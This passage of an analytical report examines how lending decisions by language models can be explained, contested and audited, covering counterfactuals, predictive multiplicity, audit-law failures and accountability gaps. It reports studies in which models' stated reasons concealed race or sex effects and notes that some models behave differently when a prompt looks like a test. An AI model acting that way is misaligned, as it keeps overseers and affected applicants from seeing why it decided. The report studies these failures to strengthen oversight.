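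The argument for overruling evidence is that people should base their beliefs on all the available evidence. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that extra information does not increase the average number of wrong decisions an ideal predictor makes. This may not hold for a real language model, because an extra document could distract it. The applicant would also have to explain why the document makes repayment more likely, and an employee would have to judge whether she is right.

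The applicant can use either of these without knowing how the model works, but she needs to see her data and be able to respond. Freiesleben and colleagues claim that the GDPR already gives her arguable rights to all three kinds of evidence. This is easiest to accept for overruling evidence, because Article 22 lets her express her point of view. Their claim about predictive multiplicity relies partly on recital 71, which creates no duties of its own.

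### What counterfactuals can still do

Huang and Grote (2026) use a lower standard in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*. They define contestability as giving a person information that provides grounds to demand that a decision be revoked. The information must be enough to trigger a review, but not necessarily enough to overturn the decision. They then ask how much a counterfactual helps with different kinds of mistake.

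Counterfactual explanations help most with discrimination. "If you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" may be enough on its own to reveal discrimination, even if it isn't the smallest change that would have altered the decision. But someone has to test the right change. A model might reject a black woman and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, yet accept a white man with the same record. With ten yes-or-no characteristics, there are 1,023 combinations of changes to check. An organisation could also choose to disclose only the counterfactuals that make it look good.

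A generally accurate model can also make mistakes about people who don't fit a pattern it has learned. Huang and Grote imagine Yaojun, a vegan whom a hospital's model rates at high risk of chronic fatigue. A counterfactual shows that the rating depends on his diet. This is reasonable for most vegans, who may get too little iron, but Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder, and has to avoid too much iron. In Freiesleben and colleagues' terms, his diagnosis is overruling evidence. He can use the counterfactual to work out which evidence to send, although it doesn't prove that the hospital is wrong. The applicant could likewise respond to a counterfactual about her five months in the job by sending her permanent contract.

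Huang and Grote consider counterfactuals an inefficient way to find errors in the data. A counterfactual about debt might happen to reveal a wrong debt figure, but the lender could simply show the applicant her record and ask if it is correct. Freiesleben and colleagues also want people to see their data. Both papers recommend letting people test a limited number of changes of their own choosing on the model. Huang and Grote, like Vredenburgh, would add caseworkers, because an applicant may not know which changes are worth testing. They limit the number of tests because too many could let someone reconstruct the model or infer other people's data.

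Freiesleben and colleagues assume that the lender and a creditworthy applicant both want the loan to go ahead, and they leave hostile cases for future work. Huang and Grote instead treat the relationship as adversarial, because a lender that helps people find its mistakes may lose their trust or face claims. Huang and Grote's assumption seems safer when an applicant disputes a refusal.

The lower standard of proof matters less in the loan case than it might elsewhere, because the credit directive lets the applicant ask for a review of the assessment without first showing that anything is wrong. Her difficulty is persuading the reviewer to change the result, and for that she needs the sort of evidence that Freiesleben and colleagues describe.

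### Twelve refusals and eight approvals

Predictive multiplicity occurs when equally accurate models give different results for the same person. A lender that uses a language model can cause this kind of disagreement just by rewording its instructions to the model.

Suppose the lender's staff write twenty versions of the instruction before the applicant applies. All twenty make the same request in different words and do equally well on past loans. The lender picks version 7 for everyday use and sets the model's temperature close to zero, so that repeated runs of one version nearly always agree. When staff run the applicant's file through all twenty versions, the model recommends refusal with twelve of them, including version 7, and approval with the other eight.

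Freiesleben and colleagues prove a lower limit on how often such a system is wrong about a person, provided that her data are correct:

$$P(\hat d\neq d)\ \ge\ \min\{P(\hat d=1),\,P(\hat d=0)\}$$

Eight of the 20 versions recommend approving the applicant, and twelve recommend refusing her. The twelve are wrong if her data warrant approval, and the eight are wrong if her data warrant refusal. A version picked at random therefore has at least an 8/20 chance of being wrong about her, so the estimated limit in this case is 40%.

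The theorem is about trained models drawn at random from one development process. Extending it to instructions works only if the lender would have been equally willing to use any of the twenty. Twenty is also a small sample, so eight approvals are compatible with a true approval rate anywhere from about 19% to 64% among all the wordings the lender might have used.

The 40% describes the procedure before anyone knows which version the lender will use, not the chance that her refusal is wrong. Once version 7 has recommended refusal, the result is wrong only if her data warrant approval, and the split doesn't show whether they do. If 80% of past borrowers with a similar split repaid, refusing people like her would be correct by the lender's 91% standard.

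Because of the split, the lender can't defend the refusal by pointing to the recommendation. Its staff had no reason to prefer version 7 to the eight versions that led the model to recommend approval. The lender should therefore let the applicant send more evidence and have an officer who has not seen the recommendation decide the case. Freiesleben and colleagues go further and think that evidence like this split can warrant reversing the decision. A majority vote across the versions would make the result depend less on one wording, but it would hide the difference between a twelve-to-eight split and a unanimous result.

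To let her or a supervisor check all this, the lender would need to have logged:

- the twenty instructions, with dates showing that staff wrote them before they saw her file
- how each version did on past loans, and which versions the lender discarded
- the model version and its settings
- the exact documents that the model received
- all twenty outputs, which one the lender acted on, and how it had chosen that version

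The lender has to do this when it makes the decision, because the provider may later withdraw the model. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that training several conventional models would be a burden, but the lender here only needs to run the same model nineteen more times. Showing that the versions are equally good would be harder, because the lender has no repayment records for people it refused.

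### Whether reasons help the loan officer catch mistakes

The loan officer could stop a wrong recommendation before it reaches the applicant. In recent experiments, explanations helped most when people could check them.

*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) reports a test, with participants recruited online, of citations that linked a chatbot's claims about data to the analytic steps and results behind them. People who had the citations rated correct claims as more accurate, and incorrect claims as less accurate, than people who saw no explanation. The lender could similarly link each figure in the model's paragraph to the relevant line in the bank statements, so that the officer could check the figure, but not whether it had influenced the recommendation.

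Even experts miss many mistakes. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed a language model's ratings of teaching videos, after the researchers had planted errors in some of the ratings. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of four-point errors but only 29% of two-point errors. They also rarely changed their own ratings, even when they recognised a problem.

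If loan officers did equally well on 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, they would object to 44 of the wrong recommendations and 90 of the correct ones. About two-thirds of their objections would therefore be mistaken. A lender that saw these figures might tell its officers to object less often, and they would then probably miss more wrong recommendations.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested directly whether a language model's reasons help people judge its answers. They recruited five groups of 25 high school graduates and asked them to judge whether answers to difficult science and maths problems from an Indian entrance exam were correct. Each person saw eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement.

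| What people saw with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, people accepted roughly half of the wrong answers, whether or not they saw an explanation. The researchers conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments make people accept answers whether or not they are correct, and that only arguments on both sides help people tell the difference. Their figures support a weaker conclusion. People who saw the full reasoning accepted more correct answers than people who saw no explanation, but no more wrong ones. Arguments on both sides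 reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by only about seven in 100, which could easily be chance in groups this small.

Participants also said whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of the one-sided arguments, which a different model wrote after the AI had answered, but for only 56.5% of the full reasoning texts. A loan officer might likewise feel she understands a recommendation best after reading an account unrelated to how the model produced it.

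*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports the best result for a language model's explanations. It used questions from the LSAT, the US law school entrance exam. When the AI was wrong, people who saw only its answer got the question right 27.5% of the time, compared with 36.2% for people given explanations by experts and 47.5% for people given a language model's explanations. Overall accuracy was 48.5% with the answer alone and 72.5% with the language model's explanations. These figures imply that the AI was right about 60% of the time, so people given the language model's explanations did better than the AI alone, while people who saw only its answers would have done better by always copying them. The published statistics also imply that only about 80 to 90 people took part, divided among four groups.

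The two experiments' results may differ because an LSAT question contains everything the reader needs to check an argument, whereas Palod and colleagues chose problems that participants could not solve themselves. A loan file falls in between. The officer can add up the repayments and check the start date of the job, but she can't tell from the file whether five months in a job makes default likely or whether the letter's tone affected the model.

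People often don't check even when they can. *Show me the evidence* (2026) cites earlier studies in which links to sources reduced reliance on wrong answers, although few people looked at the sources. The explanations that researchers have studied longest don't always help either. According to *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026), Chen and colleagues found that feature attributions made non-experts less accurate on tabular data than a control group, while similar past cases made them more accurate. Showing the officer a few comparable borrowers and whether each repaid might therefore help more than a list of Shapley values.

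The loan officer's own sense of whether the model's reasons are trustworthy may not help either. Palod and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues in which people trusted unfaithful explanations as much as genuine ones when they saw only one at a time. She normally sees just one explanation for each file, as the participants did.

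## What an audit of a language model can establish, and where it stops

Neither the applicant nor the loan officer can tell from one file whether the model's reasons are true. An auditor can compare thousands of files without relying on the reasons given in any of them. If the model recommends refusal more often for women than for men with the same finances, the auditor will see it in the refusal rates, whatever reasons the model gave. The European Commission's expert group proposed auditability as one of the measures that could replace an explanation, so it matters a good deal what audits can find.

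### The provider, the model and the application

*Auditing Large Language Models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) proposes three audits, because a provider can't foresee every use of its model and some faults arise long before a customer such as the lender gets involved.

| Audit | What auditors examine | A question in the loan case | Access they need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | The provider's quality management, development records and division of responsibilities | Who at the technology company must act when a lender reports a fault? | Staff, internal documents and training data |
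| Model | The model's performance, robustness, security and truthfulness before anyone adapts it to a particular use | Does the model cope with unusual letters? | The model's internals and training data |
| Application | Whether a product's purpose is lawful and suits the model, and how the product affects people | Does the lender's system refuse some groups more often? | Often only the ability to send queries |

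Each audit should inform the others. If the model audit finds that the model often misreads tables, the application audit should check whether the lender sends it bank statements as tables. The application audit's findings should go back to the provider, and the governance audit should check whether the provider acts on such findings.

A model audit can't establish much by itself. To measure truthfulness, Mökander and colleagues suggest TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions on 38 subjects, scored as a percentage. They warn that a model with a high score may still be unreliable in a specialised field, and lending is one. The questions are also about the world, so a model could answer all 817 correctly and still give the applicant a false account of its own recommendation.

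The scheme does not include a governance audit of the lender itself. Mökander and colleagues considered extending governance audits to companies that build on a model, but thought there were too many to make this practical. An audit of the lender's software might therefore miss that loan officers have no time to disagree with a recommendation, or that nobody reads complaints. A financial supervisor is better placed to check such things, and Guideline E-23 gives Canada's supervisor a basis for doing so.

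### What queries, internals and records can reveal

An auditor with query access can send files to the model and read its responses. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats query access as the minimum for an informative audit because it provides evidence about the particular system being audited. A description of the training method would not show how the finished model responds to a clumsily written letter. Query access also works for any kind of model and carries fewer risks than deeper access, which could, for example, leak the provider's secrets.

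Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that queries alone are not enough for a rigorous audit. An auditor who can only send queries has to guess where the faults are. If a model reacts badly to any mention of a certain illness, and one letter in 5,000 mentions it, a random sample of 1,000 letters has only about an 18% chance of including one that does.

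Auditors can search more efficiently if they have access to the model's weights and intermediate calculations. They can calculate which changes to a file would affect the output most, instead of trying changes one at a time, and look for an internal feature that responds to illness. They can also train a copy of the model a little further to see whether behaviour that earlier training suppressed comes back.

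Records of how the provider built and tested the model help auditors choose what to test. If the provider's staff had noticed problems with medical language, an auditor who read their reports would know to include letters about hospitals in the tests.

The two papers are compatible, since query access can be necessary without being enough. But the lender can only let an auditor query its system and read its instructions and logs. If the model is closed, the auditor needs the provider to grant access to the weights and training records.

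### A bias audit in numbers

One common kind of audit compares how often different groups get the favourable result. Suppose that for one type of loan, the model recommends approval for 300 of 1,000 men and 200 of 1,000 women. These selection rates are 30% and 20%. The impact ratio divides a group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate:

$$\text{impact ratio for women}=\frac{0.20}{0.30}\approx 0.67$$

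US enforcement agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 in hiring as evidence of adverse impact. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb and not the legal test for discrimination, but a ratio of 0.67 would give the lender good reason to investigate. With 1,000 people in each group, chance is a very unlikely explanation. If the model had approved 15 of 50 men and 10 of 50 women, the ratio would be the same, but chance could easily explain it.

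The ratio doesn't show what caused the gap. The women may have had lower incomes on average, or the model may have reacted to their names. To distinguish between these explanations, the auditor can run each file twice, changing only the details that indicate the applicant's sex.

The four-fifths rule is also a weak test for a lender that approves most people. Suppose it approves 90% of men and 75% of women. The impact ratio is 0.83, which passes, although the lender refuses 25% of women and only 10% of men.

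### How New York City's audit law has fared

New York City has required audits of this kind since July 2023. Under its Local Law 144, employers that use certain automated tools to hire or promote people must have an independent auditor calculate impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity every year. Employers must also publish a summary and tell candidates about the tool. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that no jurisdiction had previously required bias audits of commercial algorithms. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.67 and keep using the tool, unless another law against discrimination prohibited this.

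For *Null Compliance*, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined job seeker might. The study found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had published reports and 12 notices.

These counts don't show that the other employers broke the law. The law applies only if an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, so two employers could use the same tool and only one would need an audit. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet this test, and of the 26 that answered a survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. The study calls this "null compliance", because outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't tell how many of the others needed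 to. A lender under such a law could say that its officers merely take the recommendation into account. The CJEU made that argument harder to sustain in *SCHUFA* by considering how strongly the bank drew on the score in practice.

Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said many tools on the market, and possibly most, fall below that figure. Several said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. An employer that publishes a low ratio gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue, and its lawyers may consider a fine of up to $1,500 a day per violation the smaller risk.

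Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, later analysed all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. In 53% of them, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This need not contradict the earlier finding. The 386 ratios came from only 13 different reports, about 30 in each, and one ratio below 0.8 is enough for an audit to count towards the 53%.

Gerchick and colleagues had more serious doubts about the data. About 16% of the reports relied on test data instead of records of real applicants, and in some cases the auditors had produced the scores with a random number generator. The law also lets employers pool their records, so an employer's report may contain little or no information about its own applicants.

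In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was missing. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If a group has *a* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and *x* applicants did not state their group, then

$$\frac{s}{a+x}\ \le\ \text{selection rate}\ \le\ \frac{s+x}{a+x}$$

Both limits assume that all the unknown applicants belong to this group. The lower limit assumes that the tool rejected them all, and the upper limit assumes that it selected them all. Suppose the lender's model approves 300 of 1,000 men and 250 of 1,000 women, a passing ratio of 0.83, and another 200 applicants did not state their sex. If all 200 were women and the model rejected them, the women's approval rate would be 250 in 1,200 and the ratio would drop to 0.69. If the model approved them all, the ratio would be 1.25.

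On this assumption, the true value might be below 0.8 for 70% of the impact ratios that Gerchick and colleagues could check. They accept that the assumption is extreme. If the applicants whose group is unknown had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure would be 28%.

The city agency that enforces the law noticed few of these problems. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called its enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the agency found one problem in 32 published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. Three-quarters of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the agency. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*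 that one test caller was told to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law.

Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells these audits, say the agency fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. The agency saw no evidence of widespread violations and cited limited resources. It declined to investigate why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint. A candidate who doesn't know a tool ranked her is unlikely to complain, so the agency may continue to miss the employers that disclose least.

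Bovens's definition of accountability requires both a forum that can pass judgement and the possibility of consequences. New York's law has produced reports, but very little prospect of judgement or consequences.

### Bias that appeared only in realistic tests

An honest audit with complete data may still use unsuitable tests. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave language models CVs that differed only in signs of the candidate's race or sex, such as the name, and asked whether to interview the candidate. They also told the models not to discriminate, in four different wordings. In a simple version of the test, the four open-weight models' interview rates for Black and White candidates differed by no more than about two percentage points.

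The researchers then added the sort of detail that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details from Meta, the gap for one model, Mistral Small 24B, grew from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. Asking for reasoning before the answer removed these gaps, but they returned when the researchers told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. (For that last test they replaced Claude 4 Sonnet, which rejected almost everyone, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.)

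The largest gap was 12 points when averaged over the four wordings, but some combinations of model, company details and wording produced gaps of up to 15. The gaps always favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that phrases about diversity in Meta's description were responsible, but removing them made little difference.

Neither a keyword search nor a review by another language model found any mention of race or sex in the models' stated reasons. In a test with a gap of 10 to 11 points, Claude 4 Sonnet's decision on 63 CVs changed with the candidate's apparent race or sex, and the researchers found no acknowledgement of this in its extended reasoning. Some of these decisions may have changed by chance, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large gap in one direction. An auditor who checked the reasons instead of counting the decisions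 would have found nothing wrong.

The four-fifths rule might also have missed it. If a model selects 61% of one group and 50% of another for interviews, the difference is 11 points, but the impact ratio is 0.82, above the rule's threshold of 0.8. In a test that changes only the applicant's name, even a much smaller difference would be hard to defend.

Removing names from the files would not solve the problem. When Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college's alumni network to anonymous CVs, the models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, both historically Black colleges, over those from Georgetown and Emory. A college may suggest things other than race, but the gap shrank when the researchers reduced the influence of race inside the models. In a loan file, the applicant's street or employer could also suggest race.

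To reduce that influence, they changed the models' internal calculations as follows:

1. They ran each model on short artificial texts about people from two groups, and recorded the average of its internal numbers for each group.
2. They used the difference between the averages to find a direction that corresponds to race, and did the same for sex.
3. They calculated the midpoint between the two groups along each direction.
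4. While the model assessed a CV, they moved its internal numbers to that midpoint, at every token and in every layer.

For one direction, the correction is

$$v'=v-\bigl(\langle v,u\rangle-b\bigr)\,u$$

Here v is the list of internal numbers, u is the direction, ⟨v,u⟩ is the position of v along that direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions. If one group averages 3 and the other −1, then b is 1. The correction sets every candidate's position along u to 1 and leaves the rest of v unchanged.

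The gaps in interview rates fell below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below one. Scores on a broad test of knowledge fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model. The correction worked on real CVs even though the directions came from artificial texts, which suggests that it would also work in untested situations.

Karvonen and Marks's results help clarify the dispute about access, because they found the bias with queries alone, once the queries were realistic enough, but needed the weights to correct it. They could test the correction only on open-weight models, so a lender that rents a closed model would have to ask the provider to apply it. The tests also covered only Black and White candidates and only men and women, and they used models older than today's. A correction for race would not help an applicant whose letter contains a phrase that happens to count against them.

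### Fairness measures that cannot all be equal

Suppose an auditor has full access, complete data and realistic tests, and even knows which of the people refused would have repaid. The lender refuses applicants the model marks as likely to default. In both groups below, 80% of those refused would have defaulted (the model's precision), and the model identifies 80% of the people who would default (its true-positive rate).

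| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would default | 200 | 400 |
| Would default, and the lender refuses them | 160 | 320 |
| Would repay | 800 | 600 |
| Would repay, but the lender refuses them | 40 | 80 |
| False-positive rate (share of good borrowers refused) | 5% | 13.3% |

Refusals are equally likely to be correct in both groups, and the model identifies the same share of defaulters in each. But among people who would repay, the model is more than two and a half times as likely to refuse someone in group B as someone in group A.

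This follows from the difference in default rates. If p is the share of a group that would default, then

$$\text{false-positive rate}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}}\times\text{true-positive rate}$$

When precision and the true-positive rate are the same in both groups, the false-positive rate can be the same only if p, the default rate, is also the same. The exceptions are a model that never refuses a good borrower and one that never identifies a defaulter. If p differs between the groups, better engineering can reduce the errors, but it can't make all three measures equal unless the model refuses no good borrowers.

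Suppose the lender decides that good borrowers in both groups should face the same 5% risk of refusal. It could then refuse only 30 good borrowers in group B. If precision stays at 80%, it can refuse only 120 of the 400 people who would default, so the true-positive rate falls from 80% to 30%. It would lend to another 200 people who can't repay, harming both them and itself. The lender could keep the true-positive rate at 80% if precision in group B rose to about 91%, but that would require a model that predicts better, and refusals would then be more reliable in group B than in group A.

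The four-fifths rule adds another requirement. The lender approves 80% of group A and 60% of group B, so the impact ratio is 0.75. To reach 0.8 without changing group A's approval rate, the lender would have to approve at least 40 more people in group B, whether or not the model predicts that they will repay.

An auditor can calculate all these figures and the trade-offs of equalising any of them, but can't calculate whether equal treatment of good borrowers matters more than equally reliable refusals. Mökander and colleagues agree that the choice between definitions of fairness is normative. They think audits are still useful because audits make the choice visible, so that whoever makes it has to defend it in public.

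### Prose, new versions and paying clients

To calculate selection rates, an auditor needs results to count. New York's rules refer to a "simplified output" such as a score, tag or ranking. Suppose the lender stops asking the model for a recommendation and only has it summarise each file for the loan officer. The model would then produce no approvals or refusals to count, and any bias may lie in the wording of its summaries, as Relins and Birks warned. The auditor could compare the officers' decisions, but these also reflect the officers' own judgement. The auditor could get a better test by changing the name in a file, having the model summarise each version and giving the two summaries to different officers at random, but this would take far more work than querying a model.

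An audit also applies only to the system that the auditor tested. Gerchick and colleagues had trouble comparing audits from 2023 and 2024 because they could not tell whether the tools had changed in between. They found matching 2024 reports for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, although the law requires an audit every year. Audit results for a language model can go out of date even if the provider changes nothing. In Karvonen and Marks's study, a single instruction asking for only the top 10% of candidates brought the gap back. A lender that adds a similar instruction during a recession to make the model stricter could introduce a bias that last year's audit could not have found. Some models also behave differently when given something that looks like a test, so good results may not carry over to real use.

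Technology companies often choose and pay the firms that audit them, and Mökander and colleagues warn that a firm that depends on good relations with its clients may go easy on them. Gerchick and colleagues describe one auditor that declared that tools met its standards even when demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants. They found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool. The auditor may have been lenient, or its clients may have kept bad results to themselves, and an outsider can't tell which.

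Mökander and colleagues also want auditors to work closely with providers, who know most about their own models. This may improve the tests, but it makes independence harder to maintain. Their paper lists other possible auditors, including government agencies, non-profit organisations and industry bodies that collect fees from their members. A government agency could be more independent and consistent than a private firm, but perhaps slower.

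### What auditors propose, and what the rules of 2026 add

Supporters of auditing have good answers to some of these problems. Mökander and colleagues propose continuous monitoring to deal with changing versions. The lender could rerun a set of paired files whenever the model or the instructions change, and software could alert its staff if the gap between groups exceeded a limit. The auditor should keep some of the files secret, because otherwise the lender or provider might adjust the system to pass only on those files.

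Confidentiality agreements could give auditors deeper access without making trade secrets public. This would improve their chances of finding rare faults, such as a model's faulty response to one illness, though they could still miss some.

Independent standards would make results easier to compare, since auditors don't all calculate the impact ratio the same way now. The city's definition compares each group with the most successful one, so no ratio should exceed 1, but Gerchick and colleagues found at least one that did in 54% of the audits. They recommend a public archive that keeps old reports, a standard format, and a version number for every tool. A standard could also specify which fairness measure to use and what result counts as a pass, in which case its writers would be making the value choices that the calculations leave open.

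If an excellent audit found no difference between men and women in paired files, the applicant would have less reason to suspect sex discrimination, but she still would not know why the model recommended refusing her application.

Two US state measures that took effect on 1 January 2026 address different parts of the problem. An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act prohibits employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect on protected groups, and requires them to disclose its use in decisions such as hiring. New York City's law lacks that prohibition, but the Illinois amendment as enacted doesn't require an audit. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires the largest AI developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, including how they use outside evaluators, but it doesn't address bias in hiring or lending.

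On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press and Forbes report that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. These measures are closest to a governance audit. The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, so a lender that rents a model from one of these companies could not use it to demand an audit report.

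## Who decides the values, and who answers for the outcome?

An auditor can tell the lender that giving good borrowers in both groups the same risk of refusal would mean lending to 200 more people who can't repay. Somebody else has to decide whether that is worth doing and answer for the choice if it turns out badly. Sceptics doubt that naming a responsible person or consulting the public changes any decisions, and expect it to produce meetings and documents instead.

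### The responsibility gap

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". His argument has three steps:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which includes being able to predict its behaviour.
2. A machine that learns can behave in ways that neither its manufacturer nor its operator could have predicted.
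3. It would then be unfair to hold either of them responsible, and the machine can't take responsibility itself.

In *Irresponsible Counselors*, Bertina and Shakeri (2026) say that writers have mostly applied this argument to self-driving cars, autonomous weapons and decision support in criminal justice. They extend it to language models that give personal advice, where they see responsibility spread across designers, service providers, regulators and the user.

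The argument also seems to fit the loan case. Suppose an odd phrase in the applicant's letter tipped the recommendation towards refusal. The technology company did not know anyone would send its model such a letter. The lender did not know the phrase mattered, and the loan officer had no way to find out. All three can truthfully say they could not have predicted this refusal.

The philosopher Deborah Johnson replied in 2015 that whether there is a responsibility gap depends on how people choose to assign responsibility, not on how complex the technology is. Dog owners can't predict when a dog will bite, yet many legal systems make them pay for the injury. Similarly, the lender couldn't predict that the model would misjudge this applicant, but it knew from its own tests that the model would misjudge some people. The lender can answer for still choosing to use the model and for deciding how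 much time officers would have to check the results.

Part of Matthias's argument still holds despite this reply. If everyone tested the system carefully and it still reacted to one phrase, there may be nobody to blame. But the applicant needs someone who must review her case and correct the result, not someone to blame. The law can give the lender that duty whether or not it was at fault.

### Who has the duty and who has the evidence

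Assigning the duty is not enough if the person who has it can't find out what happened. Suppose the lender bought its loan software from a vendor, which rents the language model from the technology company. *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, an analysis by Piernot and Ana Jankov for the privacy association IAPP, finds that EU law is getting better at settling which organisation has the legal duty. The harder problem is that this organisation often lacks the evidence it needs to explain the decision.

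| | Duty to the applicant | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Technology company | Usually no direct duty to explain her refusal | Model versions, training records, test results |
| Software vendor | Usually none, though it owes the lender whatever their contract requires | Prompt templates, settings, thresholds, records of changes |
| Lender | Must explain the refusal and let her contest it | Her file, the recommendation, complaints, how often officers disagree |
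| Loan officer | Answers mainly to her employer | Her own reasons, if she wrote them down |

Piernot and Jankov point out that companies often log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, the prompt or the settings. The lender may therefore be unable to reproduce a refusal after the vendor rewrites its prompt, even if the model stays the same.

There are two ways to ensure that the party with the duty to the applicant also has the evidence. In *SCHUFA*, the CJEU moved the duty to the credit agency, which knew how it had produced the score. The lender could instead obtain the evidence by refusing to sign a contract unless the vendor and the technology company agree to keep records of each version of the model and hand them over on request. A small lender may lack the bargaining power to get these terms. It would then have to choose a different supplier or do without the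 model, because its duty to the applicant stays the same even if its supplier won't provide the records.

Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *LAAF*, reviewed 122 studies of accountability for language models and sorted the relevant records into four layers:

- **Provenance:** what the model is and where it came from
- **Application logic:** the prompts, retrieved documents and safeguards around it
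- **Human oversight:** who reviewed the output and what they decided
- **Governance and redress:** policies, audits, complaints and corrections

For each layer, Chaturvedi and colleagues ask whether the records allow someone to reconstruct a decision, whether they lead to a named person or organisation, and whether monitoring continues after launch. The lender could use these questions as a checklist before it buys anything. But there is little evidence that the scheme improves decisions. The researchers call it a synthesis rather than a validated tool, and they rated only 28 of the 122 studies as high quality. They also treat the AI Act's high-risk duties as already in force, although the Omnibus postponed them.

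Percy and d’Avila Garcez (2026), in *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models*, want each company in the chain to answer for its own contribution. The technology company would document its tests and the model's known limits, the vendor would rely on that documentation by contract, and independent assessors would check the claims. They compare this to financial auditing and call accountability "composable", meaning assurances at one layer support those at the next.

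This works for claims that stay true when the layers are combined. But a model can pass its provider's bias tests and then favour one group once an employer adds its own instructions, as Karvonen and Marks found with CVs. Every company could then honestly report that its own part had passed. Somebody therefore has to test the assembled system, and the lender is the obvious candidate because it can see the whole file and the final decision. Percy and d'Avila Garcez propose monitoring results after launch at every level of the chain, which would partly cover this. They add that users often discover faults first.

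They also want users to answer for misuse, such as getting around a model's safeguards. In the loan case, the users are the lender and its staff. The applicant never uses the model, so this is no reason to hold her responsible.

### Responsible people without power

The lender could try to close the gap by making the loan officer responsible for every refusal. Percy and d’Avila Garcez warn against this with the example of a therapist who supervises several chatbots and takes over when one produces an alarming reply. If something goes wrong, the therapist gets the blame, although she had little chance to prevent it. They compare finding errors in polished AI text to looking for discoloured pixels in a photograph.

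An officer who has to finish forty files in an eight-hour day has twelve minutes for each. That isn't enough time to check three months of bank statements, read the letter and think about an unusual career. Her signature would show whom to blame for a mistake without making the mistake any less likely. If the lender wants her to answer for refusals, it has to give her enough time and let her overrule the model without penalty. Otherwise, the manager who set the target should answer for the result.

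### The humanities grants

US officials had to answer in court for decisions they made with a chatbot. In April 2025, the government terminated more than 1,400 National Endowment for the Humanities grants, worth over $100 million. Scholarly associations, an authors' organisation and individual grant holders sued. *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026), a federal judge's ruling in New York, describes how the officials chose which grants to terminate.

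President Trump had ordered agencies to end funding for diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), as far as the law allowed. The endowment's staff first rated existing grants by how closely they related to DEI and similar subjects. Then two officials from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, took over, though neither had experience managing grants. Fox gave ChatGPT short descriptions of projects that the staff had marked as not applicable and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He asked for a yes or no and a reason, all in fewer than 120 characters.

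Fox did not define DEI for ChatGPT and did not know how it understood the term. He and Cavanaugh did not read the grant applications. ChatGPT said yes to:

- the restoration of the oldest Dutch colonial house in Albany
- an edition of surviving laws from ancient Rome
- a history of how the plastics industry influenced building codes
- an anthology of stories about the Holocaust by Jewish writers from the Soviet Union

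Fox copied ChatGPT's answers into the spreadsheets of grants to terminate. Nobody told Michael McDonald, the endowment's acting chairman, that ChatGPT had written the reasons. He still saw that some were poor, and he emailed DOGE asking it to spare projects whose stated rationale showed no connection to DEI, though he conceded that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation, and DOGE staff then sent the termination notices with his name typed at the bottom.

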